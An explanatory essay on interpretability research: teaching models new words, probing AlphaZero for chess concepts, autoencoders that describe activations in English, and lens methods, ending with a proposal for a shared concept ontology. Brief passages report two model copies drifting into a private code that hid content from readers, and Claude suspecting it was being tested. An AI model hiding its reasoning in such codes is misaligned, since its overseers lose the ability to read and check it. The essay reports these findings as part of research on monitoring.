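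Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Gemma 2B. To control length, they used 700 instructions to train a new word to replace "ensure" in prompts such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". Gemma never met the length limits on the test instructions with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. One tiramisu recipe went from 344 words too short to the right length, although the longer version lists ladyfingers as an ingredient and never uses them.

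They trained another new word to make answers more diverse and tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 guesses 69% of the time, and within 40 guesses over 99% of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even with 100 guesses. The word made its guesses much more varied and substantially raised this chance.

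People already have words for length and variety, and this small model simply followed them badly. Only the third experiment concerned a machine's concept. Gemma rated its own responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new word for the ones it rated highly. Responses averaged 3.8 when prompts used the word with "extremely" and 3.2 when they used it with "extremely not". The phrase with "not" had played no part in training, yet it made Gemma refuse to give a tiramisu recipe, and its lowest-rated responses were often refusals. This is evidence about Gemma's standards, but a researcher could have learned the same thing by reading the lowest-rated responses.

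### Can a model explain its new word?

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B and then asked the model what the words meant, though it had never seen a description of any of them. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma's description included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

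A model can make up a description like this, so the researchers checked each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. They measured how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples:

gap closed = (score with description − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of this word, its list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average to 15.8 sentences, which closes (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65% of the gap between the usual answers and the training examples.

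The longer descriptions came from a questionnaire of twelve questions, which a stronger model condensed into a single prompt:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
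| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, which supports the view that ordinary language is enough. Single synonyms did much worse. The long description failed badly only for "like", perhaps because Gemma's answers to the questionnaire often used the word but didn't mention that habit.

A description can score well and still be misleading. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Following it reliably produces wrong answers, which explains the 127% score, but someone who learned the concept from it wouldn't expect the concept to include answers like "2 + 2 = 5".

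The word "lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the training, and cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models the same way as the new word but that people see as unrelated to it. The researchers relied on their own intuition to judge it "machine-only", and a person asked for "a lack answer" might well give a short one too.

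All seven concepts came from people, who had described them in ordinary words to generate the training examples. A better test of the argument is a concept that no ordinary word describes, which the researchers called "likely". A response is "likely" if a Gemini model assigns it a higher probability than it assigns a reference response. The researchers trained a word for this concept along with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. The "likely" word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

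However, the new word for "short" produced likely answers 72% of the time, more often than the word trained to produce them. The researchers argue that "likely" means more than "short" to the model, because only 4% of answers were short when they asked for likely answers with many numbers. But the share of likely answers also fell, to 24%. The researchers didn't compare the new word with a written description, so the experiment doesn't show that the word conveys more than a good description would.

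A trained embedding changes what the model writes, but it also can't serve as a detector, because it doesn't give researchers a way to score activations. To add the concept to a dictionary, they would still have to generate texts with and without the new word and fit a probe to the activations.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess offers a stronger test because DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays far better than any person and learned only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether it had developed human chess concepts anyway. They fitted linear probes to its activations on positions from 100,000 games in a database. The concepts included parts of the position-evaluation formula used by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 that the researchers programmed themselves, such as whether a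 player still has both bishops.

They repeated this at every layer and at many stages of training. For comparison, they fitted probes to the raw board, to an untrained network and to random labels. Many concepts were much easier to predict from the trained network. This improvement often began after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and the probes often stopped improving roughly halfway through the network's layers.

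A detector for a human concept can show where a machine departs from that concept. AlphaZero's match with Stockfish's score for threats grew closer at first, then weakened as AlphaZero became stronger. The most extreme errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's formula did not account for the coming capture, but AlphaZero's activations apparently did.

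### Concepts from AlphaZero's own play

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for useful concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. A revised version appeared as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). The method has five steps:

1. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Take one that it prefers and one that it considers clearly worse.
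2. Find a vector v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and worse continuations. For plans that work by avoiding something, reverse the inequality. Many vectors may qualify, so choose the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero.
3. Keep the vector only if it contains information found in activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games.
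4. Find positions that illustrate the concept and train another AI system on them. Keep the concept only if this system gets better at playing such positions.
5. Turn the positions into puzzles for people.

The researchers searched two layers near the end of the network. Activations there spanned more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for grandmasters' games, which suggested that the layers might contain unfamiliar concepts.

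In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The students were four grandmasters who had all won world titles. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles. All four improved at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind those moves.

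This is weak evidence on its own. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. The paper's wording changed from saying the results "show" an improvement in the 2023 version to saying they "suggest" one in the 2025 version. The study also compared the players only with their own earlier performance, so they may have learned the concepts or just that the answer to an AlphaZero puzzle is rarely the obvious attack. Giving another group puzzles based on different concepts would help separate these explanations.

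The results may not apply to weaker players, because Schut and colleagues chose champions as the people most likely to be able to learn the new ideas. An idea's absence from human games also doesn't prove that people don't know it, since strong players may have considered and rejected it.

The study supports the premise that machines can have useful concepts that people lack, but it doesn't show that those concepts need new words. The researchers taught the concepts using examples alone. They describe the concept in the queen puzzle as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies. The concepts they found often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, and a long description can convey that kind of combination.

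### Describing activations without a fixed list

Another approach is to describe each activation afresh instead of naming features in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model to do this. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

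share explained = 1 − squared error / squared error of always guessing the average activation

Their systems reached 0.6–0.8, so 20–40% of the variation in the activations was still missing from the reconstructions.

Reconstruction doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries of ordinary text. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved, apparently because the two copies had developed a private code. English is therefore not the only way to express what an activation contains, although it may be good enough. To check the final systems for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

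The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

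Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. A description of a text about Korean history, for example, named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking single claims.

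The main advantage is that the descriptions can mention things nobody thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before vodka came up in the user's message. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A dictionary would be very unlikely to include the concept "English speaker who is really Russian". But a description takes about 500 tokens per activation, which is far too many for monitoring every token.

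The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026, is much cheaper. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation affects the model's final activations, both at that token and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gave a table of weights, J, for each layer. For an activation h, the lens gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

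scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" rescales the result, and W is the table of output vectors. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the top token at several layers was "orange". The lens uses a fixed list of tokens, but the list comes with the model, so nobody has to compile it.

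To test the lens, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When Claude chose soccer, they swapped the lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, and Claude answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five answers 88% of the time. The researchers also built concept vectors by another method and split each one into a part that a few lens vectors could explain and a remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens therefore seems to find the small part of a concept's representation that the model can report.

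The lens can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection". It also doesn't show how concepts are connected, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a list has to guess the relation. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and can't tell whether these are noise, a concept with no one-token name, or something they have failed to recognise.

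For longer names, researchers can use Concept Lens, which Gong and colleagues published in August 2026. Its two versions averaged 37% and 55% on their top-ten test, compared with 22% for a method with a predefined list of concepts. When they split words such as "airport" into two tokens, the method still matched them to the vector for the whole word at least 98% of the time. Concept Lens can also reveal something absent from the model's answer. A model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a version that contradicted itself, but the readout for the contradictory version included "contradiction between the statements".

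All three methods depend on words the model already has, so they can describe an unfamiliar concept only by combining familiar ones.

Without a fixed vocabulary, results are also harder to count and compare. A detector for envy gives every text a score, but if a free-text description doesn't mention envy, the concept may be absent or the description may have omitted it. To measure how often Claude suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to use another model to classify each description as mentioning a test or not, which in effect restored a fixed category. They counted a transcript as positive if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. Under that rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), if the errors were independent.

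### Adding a new name to a shared ontology

For a new name to be useful to other teams, they need to be able to find the same concept in their own models. Suppose researchers repeatedly find a feature that is active when a text states a rule and then makes an exception so broad that the rule hardly applies. They call it a "holerule". An entry in a shared ontology could contain:

- **A definition.** "A rule with an exception that covers most of the cases the rule seems to forbid."
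- **A link.** Holerule ⊑ Rule, since every holerule is a kind of rule.
- **Matched examples.** "Staff may not work from home unless they would prefer to" is a holerule. "Staff may not work from home unless the office is flooded" is not.
- **Borderline cases.** These could include a rule with dozens of narrow exceptions, with a note on how to label it and why.
- **A record of its origin.** This would give the model, layer and method that produced the feature.

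The examples should be texts, so that any team can use them. Every team should start from the same set, because a different set can produce a different detector.

The definition may have to be incomplete. If the concept is like the one in the queen puzzle, people will learn it mostly from the examples. That is acceptable if they can then recognise new cases.

Before admitting the name, the ontology's editors could ask for four tests:

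1. One group of people studies the full entry, and another gets only the best description in existing words. Both sort the same 100 new texts. If the second group does just as well, the new name is a convenient abbreviation rather than a new concept. It may still be worth having.
2. A second team fits a detector on a different model, using only the entry. It should pass the same tests as any other dictionary entry.
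3. Both teams check that changing the concept's direction has the predicted effect on their model's output, and that the effect differs from that of the nearest existing concepts.
4. Both teams look for the concept in ordinary text. If it appears only in one company's staff handbook, it is probably too narrow to deserve a shared name.

During these tests, the teams should use a neutral label such as "concept 4127" in any prompt, because a model may split "holerule" into "hole" and "rule" and respond to those words instead of the definition. The "lack" experiment also shows that a single word can have unintended effects.

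A concept that passes the tests only on its original model may be real but specific to that model. The editors could mark it that way, as with the subscript on "sentiment", but linking it to other concepts would be difficult. Gemma's version of "good" probably overlaps with the human one, with neither containing the other, and none of the three links between WordNet and SUMO fits that relation. An "overlaps with" link would be accurate but would allow hardly any inferences, because knowing that Gemma rates an answer as good would not tell us whether a person would.
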